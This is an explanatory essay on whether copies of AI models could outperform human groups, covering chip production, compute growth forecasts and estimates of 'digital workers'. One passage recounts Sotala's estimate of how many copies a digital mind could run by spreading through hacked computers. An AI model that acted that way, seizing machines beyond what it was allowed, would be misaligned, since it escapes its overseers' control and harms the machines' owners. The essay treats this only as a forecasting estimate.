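# Mass-Produced Chips, Parameter Tuning and Coordination: How Machine Intelligence Could Outpace Human Groups

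## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as answering a question, writing a program or planning an experiment. One long-running argument compares AI systems with groups of people, such as a company or a research field. Such groups can solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, an ability researchers call collective intelligence. According to the argument, AI systems have three advantages over human groups: factories can mass-produce the chips they run on, developers can adjust a system once and copy the result to every machine, and the copies can exchange information digitally much faster than people can talk. If this continues, groups of AI systems might come to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A system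 that does so is usually called artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

The argument leans heavily on a few technical words, "copy" above all, and it is easier to judge once their meaning is clear.

### One question and a million copies

A chatbot runs on a neural network, in effect a huge formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer sets these numbers by training the network. The network produces an output, software measures the error, and an algorithm works out the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs to reduce the error. The algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to match, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the usual order. Training on large collections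 of human-made data comes first, followed by several stages of fine-tuning, which is further training for a skill, a style or a field. The developer then freezes the parameters, so conversations with users don't change them.

Inference means running a trained model. Software splits the question into tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication; FLOP/s means operations per second. In a model that uses every parameter for every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, or about 60 trillion for a 300-token answer.

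Meanwhile, a million other people are asking the same chatbot about tax forms and tennis elbow. Each of these running sessions is an instance, or copy, of the model. The instances all use the same parameters, but the company doesn't need to store a separate set for each, because one set loaded onto a group of chips can serve many conversations at once. The instances differ only in the text they are processing. The bread instance has no access to the tennis-elbow text, and no information passes between the two unless somebody builds a channel for it.

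An instance works as an AI agent when it uses tools to finish a task in a series of steps, such as looking up recipes, running a calculation and ordering flour. The argument is mostly about agents, because instances that each answer a different person's question are not working as a group.

### The argument in five steps

1. Factories can make the hardware that AI runs on in growing quantity.
2. A model's skill lies in its parameters, which developers can tune and then copy exactly.
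3. Copies can exchange information faster and more fully than people can.
4. So the combined ability of AI systems can grow much faster than the combined ability of human groups.
5. So it could surpass theirs.

Each of the first three steps combines engineering facts about the present with a forecast. The last two steps are only forecasts.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year over the long run, that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, and that more efficient algorithms add a gain of about 3 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Ten more years of tenfold growth would give a factor of 10 billion, so for every instance that runs today, there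 would be enough effective compute to run more instances than there are people. Hardware would account for only part of this growth. The two hardware rates compound to a factor of about 550,000 over ten years, mostly because of rising spending, and software would have to supply the rest. Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in each rate also compounds, and that more advanced models may each need much more computing, which would leave fewer instances than the factor of 10 billion implies.

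The copying in step 2 is about as well supported as any part of the argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call easy and exact reproduction one of the most basic features of software, provided there is hardware to run it on. The claim that tuning will keep raising skill, and will do so on the tasks that matter, is still a forecast. Copying a model does not make it more skilled, so a million instances of a model that cannot tell a sound proof from a flawed one would still be poor referees of mathematics.

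Step 3 is a fact about speed. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and identical instances can pool their gradients during training. This pooling is central to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's case for digital learning. Step 4 depends on a separate claim, that faster exchange makes a group better at solving problems. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open research question how far near-identical language models can achieve more together than separately.

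Step 5 also does not follow from step 4 alone. A faster-growing quantity overtakes another only if the growth lasts long enough, and human groups can use AI tools themselves, which raises the level that AI has to pass. If "could" means only that nothing known rules the outcome out, step 5 is a modest claim, but if it is meant as a prediction, every earlier forecast has to hold. Step 5 does not require recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, although that would speed up the whole sequence.

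### Where the three drivers come from

The ideas behind this argument predate today's chatbots. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one, whether it is an artificial general intelligence or an "upload", a hypothetical human mind moved into software. It covers advantages in hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, along with human handicaps such as biased reasoning. On copyability, Sotala compares producing a new human worker with copying a digital mind. A child needs nine months of gestation and then two or three decades before doing productive work, and costs 216,000 to 252,000 dollars over the first 18 years in the United States, whereas copying a digital mind requires only hardware for the new copy.

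Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a mind could run by spreading through hacked computers. He divided the computing power available by the power each copy needs. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, was getting about 10^15 FLOP/s from 290,000 machines. A network of 350,000 hacked machines, the largest figure he had found, would supply about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s if each machine were a hundred times faster. At 10^13 FLOP/s per mind, that is enough for 12,000 copies. The figure of 10^13 was close to a guess, since the estimates he cites for running a mind range from 10^11 to 10^25 FLOP/s. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range he quotes for uploads, the same network could not run one copy.

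The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a longer list, of five hardware and five software advantages, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The passage is online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Two of the software advantages bear directly on groups. A "copy clan" of identical programs with a common goal would avoid the disagreements over goals that slow human organisations down. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases periodically, so that each had whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

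Genewein and colleagues name six advantages and claim that all six grow as computers get faster or more plentiful, widening the gap between people and machines. The advantages in the lists fall under the three drivers roughly as follows.

| Driver | Sotala | Bostrom, via AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced hardware | Faster serial processing; more parallel processing and memory | Speed of components; internal communication speed; number of components; storage; reliability and lifespan | Input and output speed; internal processing speed; working memory and memorisation; ability to move between computers |
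| Parameters that developers can tune and copy | Better algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation; copyability | Editability; duplicability; new modules and algorithms | Lossless replication |
| Coordination between copies | Perfect co-operation; superior communication; transfer of skills | Goal coordination; memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experience |

The three lists don't fully match. Sotala puts copyability under co-operation, and his human handicaps have no row in the table. He and Bostrom both count shared goals as an advantage, but the DeepMind report leaves them out of its list of six, though it suggests elsewhere that copies of one base model could tend strongly toward the same goals. The overlap should not count as three independent confirmations, because Sotala cites Bostrom's earlier papers and the DeepMind report cites Bostrom's book. The two earlier lists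 also describe hypothetical minds, so their agreement with a 2026 report mainly shows that the idea has been stable.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom also distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things other animals cannot.

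The five-step argument is chiefly about collective superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, as given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires the whole to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing companies do not qualify, although AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* treats them as strong examples of collective intelligence. Faster chips also bring in speed superintelligence. Quality superintelligence is harder to account for, because more copies do not supply it directly. It would have to come from better training, or from something a well-organised group can do that its members cannot. Bostrom argues that any of the three kinds could eventually build the other two. That may be right, but it applies only once one of them exists, which the argument still has to establish.

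Numbers are also a weaker lever than speed. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet: one person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. A group needs a task that divides into parts, and it pays for communication between them. Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes for computer processors, puts a figure on the first problem. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

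1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

The same formula applies to copies of a model. If 95 per cent of a job can be divided, a million copies finish it about 20 times as fast as one, and a further million make almost no difference. Sotala adds the standard reply, due to the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that the divisible part is what grows. So a million copies may help a great deal with a million experiments, even if they are little help with a single difficult proof.

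A reader's comment under the same notes took the doubt further, using science as an example. The commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The estimate is informal and the thread contains no data to check, so it is weak evidence, but under either explanation results do not grow in proportion to the number of minds.

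Hendrycks (2023) makes the strong version of the case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He writes that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons, so an AI might, other things being equal, have the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second of ours. He also writes that an AI could maintain thousands or millions of relationships with other AIs, while a human brain can keep up 100 to 200 meaningful ones. These are predictions, and the first rests on a shaky comparison. We can infer how fast an AI thinks from its chip's clock speed only if we know how many operations a thought takes, and the bread question took about 200 billion operations per token.

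### What the same writers concede

Genewein and colleagues grant that analog computation, which works with continuous physical quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They add that a digital system must convert signals between analog and digital form whenever it senses or moves anything in the physical world.

Genewein and colleagues also report a concern from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that counts against step 3. People take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. Lawrence argues that this narrow channel forces them to form deep models of the world and of one another, because they could not plan or communicate otherwise. A machine with a wide channel doesn't face this constraint and may never learn to form such models. Training on human writing seems to transfer at least some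 human abstractions to AI models, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it transfers enough.

Bostrom makes narrower concessions in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces. In 2014 he thought the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, and that only the top supercomputers reached the range of plausible estimates for a brain. He also noted that direct memory sharing needs a common format, so it should work between copies of one program but may fail between systems from different developers.

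Sotala argues that nearly every advantage beyond hardware and copying depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. Neural networks are easy to modify, because an algorithm can change every parameter, but nobody can tell what a particular change will do by looking at hundreds of billions of numbers.

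## How AI chips are mass-produced and how fast their number grows

Copying a model is easy, but every running copy needs hardware, so the argument depends first on how quickly factories can make more of it. The hardware consists mainly of AI accelerators, chips that do very many multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs, after the graphics chips they descend from. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all AI accelerators, and demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press.

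AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore measures them in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers written with eight binary digits, a coarse format that is accurate enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

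### From design to finished chip

Production starts with a design, which takes engineers and software but almost no material. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia's chips alone supply over 60 per cent of it. Some share the work with other companies. Google, for example, plans the general architecture of its TPU chips, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A finished design can be used for any number of chips, so design limits what each chip can do but not how many can be made. Nvidia's main generations have arrived about two years apart: Hopper (which includes the H100) in late 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026.

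A factory then prints the circuits. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds up layers of transistors and wiring by projecting patterns of light onto the surface and etching material away. The wafer is then cut into rectangular pieces called dies, which will do the arithmetic. Printing capacity grows slowly because new factories take years to build and equip. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, that the capacity of TSMC's most advanced lines grows by about 15 per cent a year, doubling in roughly five years.

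AI chips have multiplied much faster than that because they started with a tiny share of the production lines. Dean estimated the share at 3 per cent or less in 2023. Epoch AI found that by 2025 the four largest American designers used about 12 per cent of advanced production. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls this an overhang, because chip-making was already an enormous industry when ChatGPT appeared and AI companies could draw on capacity that others had built.

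The overhang will run out if growth continues. If the wafer area needed for AI chips grows 1.65 times a year, which is Dean's rate, and wafer capacity grows by 15 per cent a year, AI chips' share of that capacity will rise from 12 per cent in 2025 to more than half in 2029 and all of it in 2031. Makers of phones and computers want the same wafers, so supply should tighten sooner. Dean expected this to happen after 2027, with growth in chip production falling from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year.

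The die can hold very little data. A model's parameters sit beside it in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking eight, twelve or sixteen memory chips and connecting them vertically. Dean estimated SK Hynix's share of this market at about 60 per cent, with Samsung and Micron catching up. HBM production lines expanded 2.5-fold in 2024. Dean assumed raw capacity would then double each year, but reduced this growth by a factor of 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make. Output would therefore grow about 1.65-fold a year, doubling in about 17 months.

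Packaging joins the die to its memory stacks through very dense connections. TSMC does about 90 per cent of this work too, with a process called CoWoS. Its packaging capacity grew 2.5 times in 2024, and it announced plans for growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean again settled on growth of 1.65 times a year.

Memory and packaging have no spare capacity left. Epoch found that the same four designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, so a company that wants more AI chips has to wait for new production lines. Politics can also tighten supply. In the last quarter of 2024, other buyers took about 38 per cent of HBM, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* links to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls.

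By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That suggests memory has become the tighter of the two limits, although designers are also putting more of it on each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its successor, the H200, has 141.

### Servers, buildings and electricity

An accelerator needs to be mounted in a server with ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment before anyone can use it. Nvidia assembles some servers, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many more. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs, while the standard Blackwell rack, the NVL72, holds 72 and costs around 3 million dollars. Assembly is probably the easiest step to expand, since several companies can do it.

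Scarcity and Nvidia's market position affect the price of a rack more than factory costs do. Epoch estimates that a Blackwell B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000. A price cut would let buyers get more for their money, but it would not increase the number of chips produced while memory and packaging are in short supply.

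The racks then go into a data centre, which needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of 35 billion dollars. Installing delivered chips is comparatively quick. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to do it in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Buildings have not held back the largest projects much so far either, since Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

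Electricity's effect on growth is harder to judge, because new power stations and transmission lines take years to build, but newer chips do more computing with the same supply. A data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put AI's total draw in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that an installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while a Blackwell GPU needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. Replacing H100s with Blackwell GPUs therefore gives an operator about 1.75 times the computing power from the same connection.

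### Sales, stock and the power of each chip

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of the AI chips it tracked at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave about 16 million for the end of September 2025 and about 20 million for the end of December. The January figure relied on Nvidia's accounts up to October 2025, which probably explains most of the difference between it and the year-end figure.

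Fewer chips than that were operating at the end of 2025, because Epoch counts chips on delivery. If installation takes one or two quarters, the number operating was between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's total also includes retired chips, but this matters little for now because most of the stock was sold in the last two years. The estimates are imprecise, with most ranges extending a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

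Epoch AI has published two growth rates for sales of AI computing power. In January it reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. In October it reported 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Both rates describe new sales, although the January finding is worded like a statement about total capacity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains that Epoch fitted the January trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The rates differ mainly because they cover different years. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of 3.35 times a year, which is close to the January figure.

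The slower rate is the better estimate of current growth. Epoch saw some signs of further slowing in October but could not distinguish them from chance. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin chips by the end of July.

Growth in the installed stock of AI chips lags growth in sales. The stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. If the stock ended the year at 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of them were new. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add another 33 million and make the stock grow 2.7-fold. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock's annual growth would approach 2.5-fold in later years. If factories instead only repeated their 2025 output, the stock would still grow by two thirds in the first year, 40 per cent in the second and a little under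 30 per cent in the third.

For Nvidia, Epoch's quarterly table shows roughly how much of this growth came from more chips and how much from better ones. The company sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 466,000 in the last quarter of 2023, or 2.7 times as many. Their combined computing power grew faster, to 5.8 times the earlier level, because the H100 was replacing the A100, which counts as a third of an H100.

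A year later the number had grown another 2.6-fold, to 1.2 million, and total computing power only about 2.8-fold. More than a quarter of those chips were H20s, a weakened model for China that counts as 0.15 of an H100. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. In all three comparisons the number of chips grew faster than the computing power of each chip, which fits the argument that mass production matters.

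The overall pace, though, is well below the 3.75 times a year that Genewein and colleagues' two hardware rates imply. Epoch puts the improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips at about 30 per cent a year, and finds that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, grows by about 70 per cent a year. Together those rates give growth of about 2.2 times a year, close to the 2.5 that Epoch measures in sales. Over ten years, 2.5 compounds to a factor of about 9,500, compared with about 550,000 for 3.75. The smaller factor is still enormous, but much more of the total gain would have to come from software.

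### Why capacity for agents grew faster

According to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over one year, while raw capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Epoch calculated the higher figure using its new Inference Performance Index, which accounts for operations per second, memory, and communication between chips.

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. When a system serves many conversations at once, they can share each fetch, but each conversation also needs its own memory. This memory holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text so that the system does not have to recompute them for every new token.

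Agents fill this store quickly. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI systems, tool results lengthen the text, the model often writes only a few hundred tokens in reply, and the same opening text is repeated each turn. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations strain HBM and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory or disks.

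A chip in this position can sit partly idle. Its arithmetic units and its connection to memory have spare capacity, but there is no room to store another conversation. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) identifies this lack of room as an extremely important limit on agents that the usual models of chip performance leave out.

A made-up but plausible example shows how far this can separate the two measures. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and takes up 100 gigabytes, at one byte per parameter, and each agent's cache takes 4 gigabytes. A pair of H100s has 160 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 60 after the model is loaded, enough for 15 agents. A pair of H200s has 282 gigabytes, which leaves 182, enough for 45. Epoch rates the H100 and the H200 equally, so each pair counts as two H100-equivalents, but the H200 pair has room for three times as many agents.

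The H100 pair, like any larger group of chips, needs fast links to work this way. When a model is spread over several chips, they have to exchange partial results for every token, and a slow link leaves the chips idle. The NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs closely enough to work on one model together. Forkast, a trade news site, reported early results from an Artificial Analysis benchmark in which the newest version of this rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, roughly 20 times as many as H200s did. This result comes from one benchmark at one speed, and the gap may be smaller for other workloads.

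For an argument about groups of agents, 4.6 is the more relevant figure, but projecting it forward would be risky. Part of the gain probably came from relieving a shortage. In the example, 76 per cent more memory tripled the number of agents, but no later upgrade of the same size could triple it again, because less of the new memory would go to waste. Once chips have enough memory, arithmetic again becomes the limit. The extra capacity also depends on HBM, which is already scarce. Even so, Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent during the year.

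### Five more years of growth

Compounding makes the gap between growth rates easy to underestimate. The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It compares two possible growth rates for chips with that of the human population, which is now a little under 1 per cent a year.

| | End of 2025 | Growth per year | End of 2030 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock, fast case (H100-equivalents) | 20 million | 2.5 times | 1.95 billion | 98 times |
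| Chip stock, slow case (H100-equivalents) | 20 million | 1.5 times | 152 million | 7.6 times |
| Human population | 8.2 billion | just under 1% | 8.6 billion | 1.04 times |

At the start there is one H100-equivalent for about 400 people. By 2030 there is one for every four or five people in the fast case, and one for every 57 in the slow case. The number of chips therefore grows much faster than the population in both cases, though these ratios don't measure what a chip can do compared with a person. Even the slow case assumes a drop in production, since it would add only 10 million H100-equivalents in 2026, fewer than factories delivered in 2025.

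Electricity supply would limit the fast case. Even if each H100-equivalent needed only 300 watts by then, a little over a third of what a Blackwell system needs for the same work, 1.95 billion of them would draw nearly 600 gigawatts. Dean put total US generating capacity at 1,280 gigawatts in 2025. The slow case would need about 46 gigawatts, close to what AI already draws.

Dean's own assumptions give a result in between. He assumes that production grows 1.25-fold a year after 2027 and that efficiency improves 1.35-fold a year, for combined growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Two years of 2.5-fold growth followed by three years of 1.7-fold growth would give roughly 600 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 30 times the starting stock.

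Spending would also have to keep pace. Epoch expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of 1 trillion dollars in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The hyperscalers planned spending growth similar to the previous year's 70 per cent, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend 50 billion dollars on computing, triple its 2025 figure. Dean had forecast 600 billion dollars of data-centre spending for 2026 and did not expect 1 trillion until 2027, so investors have so far been more willing to spend than a fairly bullish forecaster expected.

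The companies may not be able to increase spending this fast for long. Epoch calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. If chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, spending must grow about 1.9 times a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5 times a year. Starting from 1 trillion dollars in 2026, spending would reach about 14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world output. If the computing power sold grew 1.5 times a year instead, spending would need to rise by only about 15 per cent a year.

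### The laboratories' share of the chips

The companies that train the most advanced models have grown faster than the chip industry as a whole. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Epoch derived these figures from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and got almost the same number for 2025 from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

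OpenAI could grow at that pace because most of the world's AI chips were in use elsewhere. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20 to 30 per cent of those in operation. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used about another 15 per cent. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. These shares are rougher than Epoch's sales figures, partly because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips.

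A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total only while its share is rising, which cannot continue indefinitely. In an example from Epoch, the two leading companies together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If the total grows only 2.5 times a year, as the October sales figures suggest it soon will, they reach 80 per cent in about three years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's stock does. The leading companies' past growth therefore overstates how fast factories can increase the supply of chips, because part of that growth came from gaining a larger share of existing chips.

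Epoch calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep quadrupling after that point. Seven doublings from the 2026 level would take that spending above today's entire world output, so Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI itself makes the economy grow dramatically faster. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly when the leading companies slow down, because they could keep adding chips on a flat budget. With gains of 30 per cent a year, the same money would buy almost three times as much computing power after four years.

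## How many AI workers a stock of chips could run

Even with slower growth, AI companies would own an enormous number of chips, but a chip count doesn't tell us how much work the chips could do. Comparing them with a workforce takes a different unit. The usual one is the digital worker, meaning the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. The number of digital workers is

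(operations available per day × share actually used) / operations needed for one person's working day.

The number of AI workers a stock of chips could run is the number of operations the chips can perform in a day divided by the number of operations in a day of human work. The first number is an engineering estimate, accurate to within a factor of a few, but the second is much less certain because nobody knows how to count the operations in human work.

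### From chips to tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI did this calculation for OpenAI, with GPT-5 as the model. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models for customers. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 480,000 of them could in theory do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Real systems fall far short of that, partly because chips are idle while data loads from memory. Epoch assumed that OpenAI used between 5 and 30 per cent of the peak and arrived at about 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly an eighth of the theoretical maximum.

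OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so OpenAI's chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, those messages would total 16 trillion tokens. Software developers who pay for direct access to the model might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The agreement is encouraging, though the usage estimate would change in proportion to the assumed message length.

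### Three ways to measure a working day

Epoch's first conversion uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch takes to be about 380 words per minute. Over eight hours, that makes about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch doubts. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would, but it needs many more than a person for other work. The second conversion is therefore based on the number of tokens GPT-5 uses per task. METR, a research organisation, gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a programmer an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million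 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

An older method divides the chips' computing speed by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, chips that perform 10^25 FLOP a day match about 116,000 brains.

| Conversion | Needed for one person's day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
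| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, around the clock | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 116,000 |

Epoch combined the first two conversions into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also describes the brain-based count as around 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. Part of that gap arises because the token conversions compare a full day of chip time with eight hours of human work, while the brain conversion has the brain running all day. With an eight-hour day for the brain too, the count rises to about 350,000, a twentieth of Epoch's median.

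The brain method still deserves the least weight, because the estimates Sotala collected of the computing power needed to run a mind span fourteen orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are the best basis of the three because they measure completed work, although they are all software tasks.

Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI laboratories. It is a tiny fraction of the world's working population, which is in the billions.

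### The count at the end of 2026

OpenAI has many more chips now. It had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and about half went to research and development, according to Epoch AI. That leaves about 870,000 for running models, which would raise the count from 7 million to about 13 million if nothing else changed. Another year of growth would raise it to about 32 million if OpenAI's stock grew 2.5 times, the rate for the whole chip industry, or to about 51 million if it grew four times, OpenAI's own past rate. These figures are calculated from Epoch's numbers, and the uncertainty grows with them. The original interval would now run from about 2 million to 2 billion.

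The arithmetic also wrongly assumes that the chips do the same kind of work as in 2025. According to an OpenAI figure cited by vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, the coding agent Codex generated 64 per cent of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT produced for business customers in June 2026. Agents work with long texts, so each chip can serve fewer of them.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how large the effect is. It estimates how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, an open model that Epoch rates close to GPT-5. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The table converts the estimates into numbers of workers at 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, the rate implied by Epoch's 19 trillion tokens and 7 million workers.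 The last column multiplies the results by 3.4, Epoch's estimate of a year's growth in this kind of capacity.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, end of 2025 | Digital workers, end of 2025 | Digital workers, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 640 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 16 million | 54 million |

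Every row uses the same model and chips, but the number of workers changes 40-fold depending on how much text each one has to read. Epoch cites evidence that requests from coding agents average about 25,000 tokens, but long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

A report from October 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, bases its estimate on memory instead. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent writing 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, would write about 3 million tokens a day if it ran without a break, and so count as about one digital worker. On that basis, 32 to 51 million digital workers for OpenAI alone looks too high for agent work at the end of 2026, since the company runs its models on only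 a few per cent of the world's chips.

Actual use is smaller than all of these capacities except the lowest. Epoch cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion per second, counting both the text that models read and the text they write. If one token in nine is output, the ratio Epoch assumes for Google, the world was using enough tokens in early 2026 to equal about 18 million digital workers. Much of Google's share went into summarizing search results, which few people would have hired someone to do.

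### Many slow workers or fewer fast ones

At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes about four times as fast as Epoch estimates a person thinks. Operators can run agents faster, but beyond a certain point they can run fewer at once.

The trade-off arises because users share each fetch of the model's parameters from memory. Epoch modelled a rack of 72 Blackwell chips whose users each submit 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. With *B* users, a full round of answers takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds if *B* is below about 869. Above that, the chips run out of arithmetic capacity, and a round takes 1.5*B* milliseconds.

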